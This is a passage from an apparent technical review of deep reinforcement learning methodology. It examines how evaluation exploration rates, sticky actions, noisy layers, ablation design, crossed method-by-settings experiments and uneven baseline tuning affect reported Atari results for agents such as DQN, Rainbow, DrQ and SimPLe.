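| ε_x | Random actions in 30 minutes | Average time between them | Chance of 100 decisions with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,700 | 0.7 seconds | 0.003% |
| 0.05 | 1,350 | 1.3 seconds | 0.6% |
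| 0.01 | 270 | 6.7 seconds | 37% |
| 0.001 | 27 | 67 seconds | 90% |

These figures slightly overstate the disruption, because a random draw sometimes picks the action the agent would have chosen anyway. In a game with four available actions, this happens a quarter of the time, so 1,350 random draws change about 1,010 actions. With the console's full set of 18 actions, they change about 1,275.

The last column matters in training too. At an ε_x of 0.1, the agent almost never gets through 100 decisions, less than seven seconds of play, without an interruption, so it collects very little experience of anything that requires a long, exact sequence of moves. The network's targets are also computed as if the agent will choose the best action at every later step, so its value estimates leave out the reward lost to future random actions. Lowering the evaluation rate brings the agent's play closer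 to what those estimates describe.

How much harm a random action does depends on the game. In Q*bert, one wrong move can send the player off the edge of a pyramid. Suppose that one random action in 100 loses a life. The agent would then lose a life this way about every two minutes at an ε_x of 0.05, but only about once in 111 minutes at 0.001, which is far beyond the 30-minute limit.

Random actions can also help. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) observe in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that agents that take some random actions tend to score higher on Atari than agents that take none. One likely reason is that random actions can free an agent that is stuck. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) note in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* that in games such as Breakout the player must press a particular button to begin, and an agent that fails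 to press it can wait for a long time. With four actions, an agent would press that button at random after about 5 seconds on average if ε_x is 0.05, but after more than 4 minutes if ε_x is 0.001.

An ε_x of zero causes a further problem because the original Atari emulator is deterministic. An agent that always picks its highest-valued action plays the same game every time from the same starting point, so 100 evaluation games give no more information than one. Researchers therefore often begin each game with a random number of idle actions, up to 30, but if nothing else is random, this allows at most 31 different games.

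### The mismatch in the prioritised replay results

Schaul and colleagues' paper on prioritised replay compared agents evaluated at different exploration rates. DQN's median score of 48% was measured at an ε_x of 0.05, and the 106% for DQN with rank-based prioritisation was measured at 0.01. In a full 30-minute game, the baseline would take 1,350 random actions and the new agent 270.

"Prioritized Experience Replay" added prioritised replay to a tuned version of Double DQN and evaluated every agent with an exploration rate of 0.001. In that comparison, the rank-based version raised the median normalised score over 57 games by only two percentage points.

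| Base agent | Prioritisation | Games | Baseline ε_x | New agent's ε_x | Baseline median | New median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Rank-based | 49 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 48% | 106% |
| Double DQN | Rank-based | 57 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 111% | 113% |
| Double DQN | Rank-based | The same 49 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 117% | 113% |
| Double DQN | Proportional | 57 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 111% | 128% |

The comparisons differ in more than the evaluation rate, so they don't establish that the rate produced most of the 58-point gain over DQN. They also use different sets of games, although this can't explain the contrast. The third row gives the medians for the 49 games in the DQN comparison, calculated from the game-by-game scores that Schaul and colleagues published. On those games, rank-based prioritisation slightly lowers the median of Double DQN. But over all 57 games, it raised the mean from 418% to 454%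 and beat the baseline on 38 of them.

The base agent is harder to rule out as a cause, because Double DQN starts from a much higher score than DQN and may have left prioritised replay less to improve. Also, of the two rank-based agents, only the one built on Double DQN had importance weights and a constant priority exponent. Any of these differences, or the evaluation rate, could account for part of the contrast.

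The DQN baseline is also uncertain. Schaul and colleagues took its scores from an earlier paper on Double DQN, in which DQN earned 124.5 points on Asterix, fewer than the 164.5 for random play. Hessel and colleagues took their DQN scores from another paper, which gives 3,170.5 points on Asterix, also for games that start from positions in human play. These scores have a median of 68% over 57 games. That median cannot be compared directly with the 48% because the sets of games differ, but the Asterix scores show how much a gain over DQN can depend on which DQN scores serve as the baseline.

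The learning curves in the paper come from a separate evaluation during training, which had its own values of ε_x, 0.05 for both DQN agents and 0.01 for all the Double DQN agents. The agents built on Double DQN are therefore comparable with one another, but the charts for all 57 games also include the original DQN, which took random actions five times as often as the other agents.

Anyone with the saved networks could measure the effect of the mismatch without further training by evaluating DQN and its prioritised version at exploration rates of both 0.05 and 0.01. If DQN's median rose sharply at 0.01, the published gain would be partly due to the evaluation. A hundred 30-minute games take at most 2.7 million decisions, about 5% of the number in a standard training run. The networks should be the ones behind the published scores. Schaul and colleagues reported the best network found during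 training, and for both DQN agents the evaluations during training were at 0.05.

### One agent under two sets of exploration settings

DrQ is an agent that trains on slightly shifted copies of the screen images. Its code lowers ε_x to 0.1 in training and keeps it at 0.05 in evaluation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) calls this evaluation rate non-standard and adds a second version of the agent, DrQ(ε), with the values common in other Atari research.

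| Agent | Final ε_x in training | ε_x in evaluation | Random actions in a 30-minute evaluation game |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1,350 |
| DrQ(ε) | 0.01 | 0.001 | 27 |

They treated the two as separate agents and trained each 100 times on all 26 games. Their comparisons with other agents show why so many runs were necessary. With five runs per game, their 95% confidence interval for the gain in median human-normalised score is 1 to 21 percentage points for DrQ(ε) over data-efficient Rainbow, and −9 to 18 points for SPR, another agent for Atari 100k, over the original DrQ. In experiments of that size, an exploration setting could easily shift the median by several points without anyone noticing.

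DrQ(ε) uses different exploration settings from DrQ in both training and evaluation, so a difference in their scores doesn't show which change was responsible. A researcher could separate the two effects by evaluating the networks from each training schedule with ε at both 0.05 and 0.001. The published scores can be used to test whether the two changes together matter, because Agarwal and colleagues released the results of all 100 runs per game. A new method that uses the standard exploration settings should be compared with DrQ(ε). Otherwise, some of its advantage over DrQ may come from taking fewer random actions.

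### Sticky actions and scores taken during training

Random actions in evaluation also make it harder for an agent to succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. Machado and colleagues recommend moving this randomness from the agent to the game through "sticky actions". On every frame, the emulator has a 0.25 probability of repeating the last executed action instead of executing the agent's new one. When each decision lasts four frames, the new action takes effect on the first frame 75% of the time and on none of the four 0.4% of the time. The average delay is about a third of a frame.

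Repeating a recent action usually disturbs play less than taking a random one, because the agent chose the action itself and can plan for the emulator to repeat it. In Q*bert, for example, the agent can stop pressing a direction before the character lands near an edge, but a random action could still make the character jump.

Machado and colleagues tested whether sticky actions expose memorisation by comparing DQN with the Brute after 50 million frames. The Brute is a program that searches for a high-scoring sequence of actions and repeats it.

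| Game | Brute, no sticky actions | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no sticky actions | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute beat DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders when the games were deterministic, but it lost most of its score on all three games once actions were sticky, while DQN's scores hardly changed. In later experiments with Dopamine's agents, Castro and colleagues found that sticky actions usually lowered scores, although Rainbow seemed to do better with them on Space Invaders.

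Machado and colleagues also recommend dropping the separate evaluation. They report the average score of the last 100 training games at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames. This prevents researchers from reporting only the best network found during training. That network's score is inflated because the highest of several noisy measurements is partly due to luck. Agarwal and colleagues give an example from Atari 100k. The published scores of the CURL agent were the highest of ten evaluations during training, which made CURL look better than data-efficient Rainbow. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated data-efficient Rainbow the same way, it scored far higher than CURL.

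Scoring agents during training removes the evaluation rate as a hidden setting, but the final training rate then affects the score directly. Machado and colleagues limited games to five minutes, or 4,500 decisions. An agent with a final ε_x of 0.1 would take 450 random actions in such a game, and one with 0.01 would take 45. Castro and colleagues found little difference between training scores at 0.01 and evaluation scores at 0.001. This supports reporting training scores for agents with low exploration rates, but it doesn't show that 0.1 and 0.01 are interchangeable.

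Toromanoff and colleagues tested the effect of the whole protocol by retraining Rainbow with sticky actions, all 18 actions and no signal for a lost life, and by averaging training scores instead of choosing the best network. On a scale where 100% is the human world record, Rainbow's median fell from the published 4.20% to 2.66%. This drop of 1.54 percentage points is close to the 1.9-point gap between Rainbow and DQN under the same protocol. They had only one run per game and changed several things at once, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of sticky actions. But it shows that comparing new and old agents under different protocols can hide or create a gain nearly as large as Rainbow's over DQN.

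The time limit on games can also change a comparison. Toromanoff and colleagues compared Rainbow with their own extension of it, Rainbow-IQN, under three limits. Rainbow-IQN's lead in median score was 0.24 percentage points at five minutes, 0.15 at 30 minutes and 0.86 with no limit. In some games both agents survive until time runs out, so their scores mostly reflect the limit. A replicator therefore needs to know both the time limit and ε_x, which together determine how many random actions a game can contain.

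### Noise inside the network

Rainbow has no exploration schedule, because it acts with an ε_x of 0 throughout. Its exploration comes from noisy layers, which add random noise to the weights of the network. An ordinary layer computes b + Wx from its input x. A noisy layer computes

y = (b + Wx) + (b_n ⊙ ε_b + (W_n ⊙ ε_w) x)

where ⊙ multiplies two arrays element by element. The entries of ε_b and ε_w are random draws, which gives the letter ε yet another meaning. The network learns b_n and W_n, the sizes of the noise, along with its ordinary weights. It can therefore reduce the noise over time, and do so faster in some situations than in others. Nobody sets the speed of this decline directly.

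Researchers set the initial size of the noise with a parameter called σ₀. Hessel and colleagues list 0.5 in their main table of settings and suggest 0.1 for CPUs only in a footnote. A replicator who copies the table's value and generates the noise on a CPU therefore starts with five times as much noise as the footnote suggests. The footnote gives no scores, so the safest approach is to test both values on a few games and report where the program generated the noise.

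When Hessel and colleagues replaced the noisy layers with the fast schedule that reaches 0.01 in 250,000 frames, the median score fell. The agent did much worse on several games and slightly better on others. This shows that noisy layers beat that particular schedule, but a slower decay or a different final value might have narrowed the gap. The result also matters to users of Dopamine because its simplified Rainbow leaves out the noisy layers and relies on ε_x. Two papers can therefore report results for "Rainbow" even though one agent explores through noise in its weights and the other through random actions.

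Noisy layers also need an evaluation setting, because a program can either keep drawing noise while it measures the score or switch the noise off and use only b and W. Hessel and colleagues don't say which they did, and an ε_x of 0 is compatible with both. A replicator can evaluate the same saved network both ways and report both scores.

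## Ablations that separate the method from its settings

In an ablation, an experimenter removes or changes one part of an agent, retrains the agent and compares the scores. The result shows how much the agent depends on that part when everything else stays the same. It doesn't show whether the part would help a different agent, or whether new settings alone would have produced the same gain. To separate a method from its settings, the experimenter has to train both the old and the new method with both sets of settings.

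### Rainbow with one part missing

The best-known ablation of a deep Q-learning agent is Rainbow's. Hessel and colleagues trained the full agent and six reduced versions, each without one of Rainbow's extensions to DQN, on 57 Atari games.

| Part removed | What the part does | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised replay | Replays transitions with large errors more often | Large drop in the median score, with slower early learning |
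| Multi-step returns | Adds up three real rewards before relying on an estimate | Large drop, both early and at the end |
| Distributional learning | Predicts a range of possible returns instead of an average | No difference for 40 million frames, then a growing gap |
| Noisy layers | Explore through noise in the network | Lower median, with large losses on several games and small gains on others |
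| Dueling network | Estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action | No significant difference overall |
| Double DQN | Counters overestimated values | Little difference overall |

Prioritised replay and multi-step returns mattered most. The full agent beat both of the versions without them in 53 of the 57 games.

The result for Double DQN shows how a setting can hide the value of a method. Rainbow's distribution covers only returns between −10 and 10, and the true returns were often higher, so the agent underestimated them. Hessel and colleagues suggest that this limit already counteracts overestimation, leaving Double DQN little to correct, and that Double DQN may matter more with a wider range. When two components overlap, removing one at a time can make either look useless because the other still has the same effect.

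### What else changes when a part goes

Hessel and colleagues did limited tuning of Rainbow by hand, mostly one setting at a time. They tried three learning rates, three priority exponents and three lengths for the multi-step return, and used the same learning rate in every version of the agent. That rate is a quarter of DQN's. Schaul and colleagues had made the same reduction because prioritised replay produces larger gradients. The version of Rainbow without prioritised replay kept the reduced rate, and Hessel and colleagues don't report retuning it. Some of its drop in score could therefore come from settings that suited the full agent better.

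Removing prioritised replay also removes the priority floor, the importance weights and the schedule for β. The experiment measures the combined effect of removing them all and doesn't test the floor or the normalisation scope separately. It also doesn't vary ε_A, which may change the combined effect. At Rainbow's ε_A, small importance weights can shrink parameter updates considerably, so the version without them may have taken larger steps.

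Rainbow's prioritised replay also differs from the original in prioritising transitions by the distributional loss instead of the TD error. Hessel and colleagues found that performance with this loss was very robust to the choice of priority exponent. An agent that uses TD errors may be more sensitive to it.

Some components can't be removed without a replacement, which has its own settings. *Accelerating Atomic Fine Structure Determination with Graph Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a DQN agent for analysing atomic spectra. Its ablation replaces noisy layers with random actions, using an ε_x that starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.99 after each episode until it reaches 0.1. This decay takes 229 episodes, almost half of the 512 in the tuning runs. As with Rainbow's noisy layers, a drop in score could partly reflect the schedule chosen.

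### Repeating the ablation on small tasks

In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) asked whether Hessel and colleagues would have reached the same conclusions with far less computing power. They added each of Rainbow's components to DQN and removed each from Rainbow, testing on four classic control tasks, such as balancing a pole, and on the five MinAtar games. They averaged 100 runs per agent on the control tasks and 10 on MinAtar.

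Combining all the parts again gave the best agent overall, but the ranking of the parts changed. Obando-Ceron and Castro list the two most helpful parts of Rainbow for each of the nine tasks. Multi-step returns appear in eight of the nine lists and prioritised replay in none, even though prioritised replay was one of the two most important parts on Atari. Adding distributional learning to DQN could lower performance on Acrobot and Freeway, and removing it from Rainbow could raise performance on MountainCar and Seaquest. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly cautions that the value of Rainbow's less important parts depends on the environment, the implementation and the evaluation protocol.

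The small control tasks made many more runs practical. Training on LunarLander, the slowest of them, took less than two hours without a graphics processor, while one full Atari game took about five days on a specialised one. Ten runs on the control tasks gave confidence intervals too wide to support conclusions. Increasing the number to 100 narrowed the intervals with little extra computation.

But small tasks can also change how much a setting matters. In the control experiments, Rainbow drew 128 transitions every two steps, or 64 for each new transition, which is eight times the Atari rate. A transition at a low priority floor therefore had more chances to be drawn again, which could hide a fault that would matter on Atari. The MinAtar agents kept the Atari rate of eight draws per new transition. On the control tasks, Rainbow also updated its network every two steps and DQN only every four,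 so comparing the two directly doesn't isolate the effect of Rainbow's six extensions.

A task can also be too easy to reveal a difference. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) tests a system in which language models help design reinforcement learning algorithms. In its DQN experiments, the full system and two reduced versions all scored between 0.908 and 0.948 on MountainCar, a spread no larger than the noise between runs. On LunarLander, the same three scored 0.752, 0.638 and 0.465. Someone testing only on MountainCar might have concluded that the missing parts did nothing.

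### When prioritised replay beats uniform replay

Panahi and colleagues studied when prioritised replay helps, using tasks small enough for 30 to 100 runs per agent. Their main task was the 50-state chain, where replaying the right transitions should quickly spread knowledge of the single reward.

Prioritised replay helped when the agent only had to predict the value of each state under random behaviour. All three prioritised methods learned faster than uniform replay when the agent stored a separate value for each state, but the advantage was smaller when it used a neural network. Refreshing the target network less often reduced the simplest method's early rise in error.

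The advantage disappeared when the agent had to choose actions. On the same chain, uniform replay did at least as well as every standard prioritised method when the agent stored values in a table. With neural networks, the confidence intervals overlapped widely even after 50 runs. Prioritised replay also showed no clear benefit on CartPole, MountainCar, Acrobot or a task with a cliff to avoid. For those four tasks, Panahi and colleagues chose each method's learning rate using 30 runs and then measured performance in 100 new runs.

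They also varied several details of prioritised replay. Drawing each minibatch without duplicates helped the simplest method when the agent stored values in a table, but made little difference with neural networks. Recalculating all the priorities every 10 or 1,000 steps didn't help the networks either. This weakens the idea that outdated priorities explain the poor results, at least on a short chain.

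Panahi and colleagues left the remaining settings of the full method at the values from the original paper and drew one transition in 1,000 uniformly at random. In their prediction experiments, which used minibatches of eight, these uniform draws alone would give a transition with zero recorded error less than a 1% chance of being replayed again before it left the buffer. A larger share of uniform draws might have changed the results, but they didn't test one.

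In other experiments, prioritised replay did much better or much worse than uniform replay. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) reports DQN results on DoorKey, a grid task in which the agent must find a key and open a door. After a million steps, the agent's average success rate over five runs was 76% with prioritised replay and 20% with uniform replay.

Rare, extreme rewards can reverse the advantage of prioritised replay. In *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay*, Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof (2026) gave a Double DQN agent a choice between a certain reward of 2 and a 1% chance of 100. The gamble is worth 1 on average, but its rare wins produce large errors, so prioritised replay samples them repeatedly. Over all of training, the agent made the better choice 61% of the time with prioritised replay and 98% without it, although both versions eventually learned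 to avoid the gamble. On a slippery grid with large penalties, the success rates near the end of training were 62% with prioritised replay and 86% without it.

These gaps appeared with one group of settings, with α at 0.6 and β rising from 0.4. When Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof swept the same settings for prioritised replay and for their own corrected versions of it, tuning narrowed some of the gaps between the methods. The default settings can therefore explain part of an apparent weakness in prioritised replay.

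### Crossing two methods with two sets of settings

Suppose a paper compares its new method at new settings with an older method at its original settings. It reports two of the four combinations of method and settings. The table shows all four, with invented human-normalised scores.

| | Old settings | New settings | Gain from new settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 100% | 140% | 40 points |
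| New method | 104% | 150% | 46 points |
| Gain from new method | 4 points | 10 points | |

The paper would report a gain of 50 points, from 100% to 150%. But the old method reaches 140% with the new settings, so the new method adds only 10 points there. With the old settings, it adds 4. On average, the new method adds 7 points and the new settings add 43, which is 86% of the reported gain.

The method helps slightly more with the new settings, which is an interaction. Its size is the difference between the method's two gains:

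(150 − 140) − (104 − 100) = 6 points

A small interaction like this one doesn't change the conclusion, but a large one can. Suppose the old method scores 100% with either set of settings, while the new method scores 80% with the old settings and 150% with the new ones. The interaction is then 70 points. Averaging attributes 15 points to the method and 35 to the settings, which is misleading because neither change helps without the other. It is accurate to say that the new method improves the score with the new settings but lowers it with the old ones.

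The scale of the scores also affects the interaction. If a method multiplies any score by 1.1 and the new settings multiply it by 1.4, the four scores are 100%, 110%, 140% and 154% of the baseline. The method adds 10 points with the old settings and 14 with the new ones, although it raises the score by 10% both times. An experimenter should therefore check ratios as well as differences before concluding that a method's effect depends on its settings.

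An interaction can also arise because a score has reached its maximum. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* tests priorities based on TD errors and priorities from a vision-language model, a network that interprets images and text, both separately and together. On DoorKey, TD errors alone raised the success rate by 56 percentage points, but they added nothing when combined with the model's priorities, which already gave a 100% success rate. On Scene-5, a task with a different learning algorithm, TD errors added 18 points alone and 6 points when combined with the model's priorities.

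An interaction is also harder to measure precisely than one method's gain. If the four averages are independent and equally uncertain, the interaction's standard error is about 1.4 times that of the gain, so measuring it as precisely takes twice as many runs per combination.

### Loss and optimiser on 60 Atari games

Obando-Ceron and Castro ran the clearest crossed experiment on DQN, testing two losses with each of two optimisers. On their small tasks, where they used Adam, DQN with squared error did much better than DQN with the usual Huber loss and sometimes beat the full Rainbow agent.

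Since the original DQN used RMSProp, they then trained agents with all four combinations of optimiser (RMSProp or Adam) and loss (Huber or squared error) on 60 Atari games, with five runs each. Adam with squared error performed best and beat the original combination of RMSProp and Huber loss by a wide margin. But with RMSProp, the Huber loss tended to do better than squared error. The better loss therefore depends on the optimiser, and an experimenter who tested the losses only with RMSProp would have kept the Huber loss, which is worse with Adam. The paper charts the Atari results, including the mean and median scores, but doesn't give a single number for the gain.

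A new method that switches to Adam and squared error could easily beat the original DQN baseline even if its main idea contributed nothing.

It is less clear why squared error did better with Adam. By the paper's definitions, the two losses differ only for errors above 1, and most errors in Fujimoto and colleagues' Atari training were smaller than that. The scale of the loss in the code may also have contributed. If a program omits the factor of ½ from squared error but keeps it in the Huber loss, switching to squared error also halves the effective ε_A for small errors. A replicator can rule this out by checking that both losses give the same gradient for an error of 0.5.

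Schmidt and Schmied (2021), in *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow*, found no benefit from squared error. Their agent used a larger network, minibatches of 256 transitions and an ε_A of about 0.00002, one sixteenth of the value that Obando-Ceron and Castro list for their small tasks. A smaller ε_A makes Adam less sensitive to the scale of the loss. This might explain the different result, but so might any of the other changes.

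### A larger crossed experiment outside Q-learning

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) studied TRPO and its successor PPO, which learn action probabilities directly instead of estimating action values. The standard PPO code included extras, such as reward scaling and a different way of initialising the network, that the original PPO paper barely described or left out. Engstrom and colleagues ran a crossed experiment in which they removed these extras from PPO and added similar ones to TRPO, with at least 80 agents for each average.

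| Simulated robot task | TRPO | PPO without extras | TRPO with extras | PPO | Average gain from PPO's method | Average gain from extras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 2,735 | 3,050 | 3,292 | 93 | 408 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,142 | 2,466 | 2,513 | 73 | 397 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 674 | 1,030 | 806 | −68 | 288 |

PPO beat plain TRPO on all three tasks, but most of the gain came from the extras. On Humanoid, PPO's method scored 88 points higher than TRPO's without the extras and 224 points lower with them. Averaging the two differences gives −68 and loses this reversal, so a report should give all four scores.

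*Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* (2020) made a similar comparison and found that TRPO consistently outperformed PPO, both with and without extras. This conflicts with the Walker2d result above. A crossed experiment separates the method from the settings only for the tasks and tuning it uses, so another experiment may rank the methods differently.

### Components and settings in a newer agent

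Ablations of newer DQN-based agents show the same difficulty. In *Beyond The Rainbow*, Clark, Towers and colleagues (2024) added six improvements to Rainbow to make an agent called BTR, then removed them one at a time on five Atari games, with four runs each. The most important was Impala, a larger image-processing network, which raised the interquartile mean by 142%. Rainbow with Impala alone scored 6.3 times the human level, while the full BTR agent scored 7.7 times.

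One change to the game settings had a larger effect than that 1.4-point difference. BTR's score rose from 7.7 to 12.2 when its learning algorithm received a signal that losing a life ended future rewards, even though the game continued. Clark and colleagues therefore warn that scores with and without this signal aren't comparable.

The exploration rate during evaluation, ε_x, can change which version of an agent looks better. Clark and colleagues tested trained agents on Phoenix with three values of ε_x. One version lacked max-pooling, a step that shrinks the network's image features.

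| ε_x in evaluation | Full BTR | BTR without max-pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 330,000 | 406,000 |
| 0.01 | 194,000 | 171,000 |
| 0.03 | 94,000 | 86,000 |

Removing max-pooling seems to improve the agent when it takes no random actions, but seems to make the agent worse when it takes a few. The 95% confidence intervals overlap in every row, so the reversal may be due to chance. Still, readers who saw only one of these rows would have no reason to suspect a reversal.

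BTR also plays 64 copies of the game at once. The ablation that removes parallel play also makes minibatches smaller and updates more frequent, so it doesn't measure the effect of parallel play alone. BTR sets ε_A to 0.005 divided by the minibatch size, so a replicator must also find out whether ε_A changed in that ablation.

### Which settings to vary first

A full crossed experiment on Atari takes a lot of computing time. Obando-Ceron and Castro estimate that training one agent five times on each of 57 games takes 34,200 GPU hours, so four combinations would take 136,800. Newer agents train faster. BTR completes a standard run in under 12 hours on a high-end desktop computer, so four combinations on five games with five runs each would take at most 1,200 hours, or 50 days on one machine.

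Treating all the changed settings as one bundle keeps the number of combinations at four. Testing the method and four settings separately, each with two values, would require 32. If the bundle matters, the experimenter can then test its settings separately on fewer games. If the budget allows only one extra combination, it should be the old method with the new settings, because that shows how much of the reported gain the settings produce without the new method.

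The first setting to test is the evaluation rate, because testing it requires no retraining. Next are the settings that differ between the two agents, since a setting with the same value in both can't explain the gap by itself. The learning rate, ε_A, the scale of the loss and the normalisation of importance weights are best changed together, because they jointly determine the effective step size. Changing only one may create a mismatch that neither agent normally has.

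The pattern of the gain suggests what to test next. If the new agent leads only in the first few million frames, the exploration schedule is a good candidate. If it leads mainly in games with rare rewards, the priority floor is worth testing early. LAP's gain over ordinary prioritised replay is a good case for testing changes separately, since LAP changed the floor, the importance weights and the Huber threshold together.

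Small tasks can reveal interactions and programming errors before the runs that need more compute. They should leave room for scores to improve and keep the features that make the setting matter, such as rare rewards or a similar number of replays per transition. The experimenter should then repeat the most important comparison on a few full-size games.

### When the settings belong to the method

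Some researchers would object that a method and its settings form one package. A method that changes the size of gradients may need a different learning rate, and testing it at the baseline's rate can be as unfair as leaving the baseline untuned. Clark and colleagues lowered the priority exponent to 0.2 because earlier work recommended that value for the type of distributional learning in BTR. Testing BTR only at Rainbow's 0.5 could make its new parts look worse than they are.

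The length of training can have a similar effect. Schmidt and Schmied quadrupled Rainbow's learning rate for runs of 10 million frames, which made learning faster and improved the final scores. Keeping Rainbow's original rate at this length would penalise an agent for a setting chosen for runs 20 times as long. They also removed distributional learning without a significant loss in performance, which agrees with Rainbow's ablation, where removing it made no difference during the first 40 million frames.

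Some settings also have no direct equivalent in the other method. TRPO controls its policy updates without Adam, so Engstrom and colleagues couldn't give it PPO's falling learning rate and gradually changed the limit on TRPO's updates instead. The initial noise in a noisy layer also has no exact counterpart in an agent that explores through random actions.

The objection is strongest when the claim concerns the complete agent. Someone choosing an agent needs to know which one performs best after fair tuning, so a poor score with unsuitable settings is irrelevant. But a paper that credits its gain to a particular idea needs evidence that the settings alone don't produce the gain. Tuning each method separately, with equal effort, is fairer than forcing identical values on both. The four fixed combinations are still useful alongside that comparison, because a new method that works only with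 its own settings is harder to add to an existing agent. The reversal Perkins and colleagues saw on CartPole, where the best exploration schedule for uniform replay did badly with prioritised replay, would be a practical problem for anyone who switched the replay method but kept the schedule.

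## Equal tuning and enough runs

Even when a paper reports every setting, its new method may not have caused the gain. The researchers may have tuned the new method more thoroughly than the baseline, or trained so few agents that lucky random seeds could explain the difference. Uneven tuning can make a baseline look far worse than it is, as it did in an influential comparison on what became the Atari 100k benchmark.

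### How a retuned Rainbow caught up with SimPLe

Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) introduced SimPLe in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*. The agent learns to predict a game's next images and rewards, then practises in a simulation built from those predictions. It takes about 100,000 steps in the real game and 15.2 million in the simulation. The paper compares SimPLe with a "highly tuned" Rainbow on 26 games. On more than half of them, Rainbow needed at least twice as many real steps to match SimPLe's score, and on Freeway more than ten times as many.

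They had tuned Rainbow on one game, Pong, in runs of a million agent steps, ten times as long as the runs in the comparison. They searched over five settings and chose the standard values for Rainbow's 200-million-frame runs. With those values, the agent waits 20,000 steps before learning, a fifth of a 100,000-step run, and then updates its network only every four steps. On Pong, this baseline averaged 20.6 points after a million steps, close to the maximum of 21, but −19.5 after 100,000 steps, barely above random play.

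Later in 2019, Hado van Hasselt and two colleagues at DeepMind retuned Rainbow for 100,000 steps in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, producing data-efficient Rainbow. Kielak (2020) retuned Rainbow differently in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*.

| Setting | Standard Rainbow | Data-efficient Rainbow | Kielak's Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
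| Network updates per agent step | 0.25 | 1 | 8 |
| Rewards in the multi-step return | 3 | 20 | 3 |
| Agent steps before learning starts | 20,000 | 1,600 | 20,000 |
| Agent steps between target-network refreshes | 8,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Learning rate | 0.0000625 | 0.0001 | 0.0000625 |
| Units in the hidden layer | 512 | 256 | 512 |

The new learning rate for data-efficient Rainbow appears only in an appendix, so a replicator relying on the main text would probably keep the old one. The appendix also shows that β rises to 1 over 100,000 steps instead of 50 million.

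Data-efficient Rainbow matched SimPLe's median human-normalised score after 70,000 steps. Van Hasselt and colleagues report that its final median was roughly 25% higher than SimPLe's and that it won on 17 of the 26 games. The game scores in their appendix instead give medians of 16.1% for Rainbow and 9.8% for SimPLe, with Rainbow winning on 16 games. Rainbow is ahead in both calculations, but the exact margin is uncertain.

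Most of the improvement seems to come from more frequent updates. In the ablations, going back to one update every four steps hurt performance more than shortening the return from 20 rewards to 5. Drawing 128 transitions every four steps, which replays each transition just as often, also did significantly worse than drawing 32 at every step.

Kaiser and colleagues later improved SimPLe, partly by training its prediction model for longer. Data-efficient Rainbow and Kielak's Rainbow each beat the improved SimPLe on 13 games and lost to it on 13. Kielak's Rainbow had a median score of 20.4%, compared with 10.2% for the improved SimPLe and 2.3% for SimPLe's original Rainbow baseline. The improved SimPLe had a higher mean than Kielak's Rainbow, 37% to 29%, largely because of Boxing and Crazy Climber.

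The retuned Rainbows therefore perform about as well as SimPLe, and most of SimPLe's original lead came from Rainbow's settings. Kielak also reports that SimPLe needs more than three weeks of computing for a 100,000-step run, while the retuned Rainbow finishes within a day on eight processor cores.

### Tuning on a few games and testing on all of them

Researchers often tune on a few games because tuning on all of them takes too much compute. But the best settings often change with the game and the length of training, so the chosen values may work well on the remaining games for one method but not for another. SimPLe's baseline is an extreme case because it was tuned on one game and at the wrong training length. Kaiser and colleagues gave SimPLe a further advantage by comparing versions of it on many Atari games at 100,000 steps.

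Including the tuning games in the final average can also inflate it. Suppose a researcher tunes a method on 8 of 57 games and gains 50 percentage points on each, but nothing on the other 49. The mean over all 57 rises by 7 points. Reporting the 49 untouched games separately would show that the tuning hadn't helped on new games. It would also help when a baseline comes from another paper and may have been tuned on different games.

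The choice of test games can have a similar effect. Kaiser and colleagues kept the games on which SimPLe or their Rainbow did better than random play within 100,000 steps. Since their Rainbow learned very little in such a short run, this rule could exclude games on which only a well-tuned Rainbow would have beaten random play.

This criticism also applies to the retuned baselines. Kielak chose eight updates per step because it gave the best results, but doesn't name the games used to choose it. If they were the 26 test games, the 20.4% result is somewhat inflated too.

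### Settings that win by luck

Suppose 16 combinations of settings are equally good, and the score of a single run has a standard deviation of 10 points. An experimenter who tries each combination once and reports the best score will, on average, overstate the agent's true mean by about 18 points. The score of a baseline trained once with default settings isn't inflated this way. Averaging five runs per combination reduces the inflation to about 8 points, and retraining the best combination with new seeds removes it.

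*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a guide by Andrew Patterson and colleagues, explains that it is hard to find out how well a fully tuned system can perform, mainly because the maximum of a noisy quantity is hard to estimate. In supervised learning, the general remedy is cross-validation, which tests settings on data held back from training, but the guide notes that it isn't obvious how to apply this to reinforcement learning.

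Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, measured how much performance changes on new seeds. They used a budget equal to ten full training runs to tune PPO on Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a jointed pendulum. Random search tries random combinations of settings. DEHB, an evolutionary method, tries many combinations in short runs and continues only the most promising. The scores below are penalties, so lower is better.

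| Seeds used in tuning | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, new seeds | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 137 | 71 | 341 |
| 3 | 88 | 99 | 76 | 381 |
| 5 | 89 | 117 | 79 | 465 |
| 10 | 108 | 100 | 156 | 465 |

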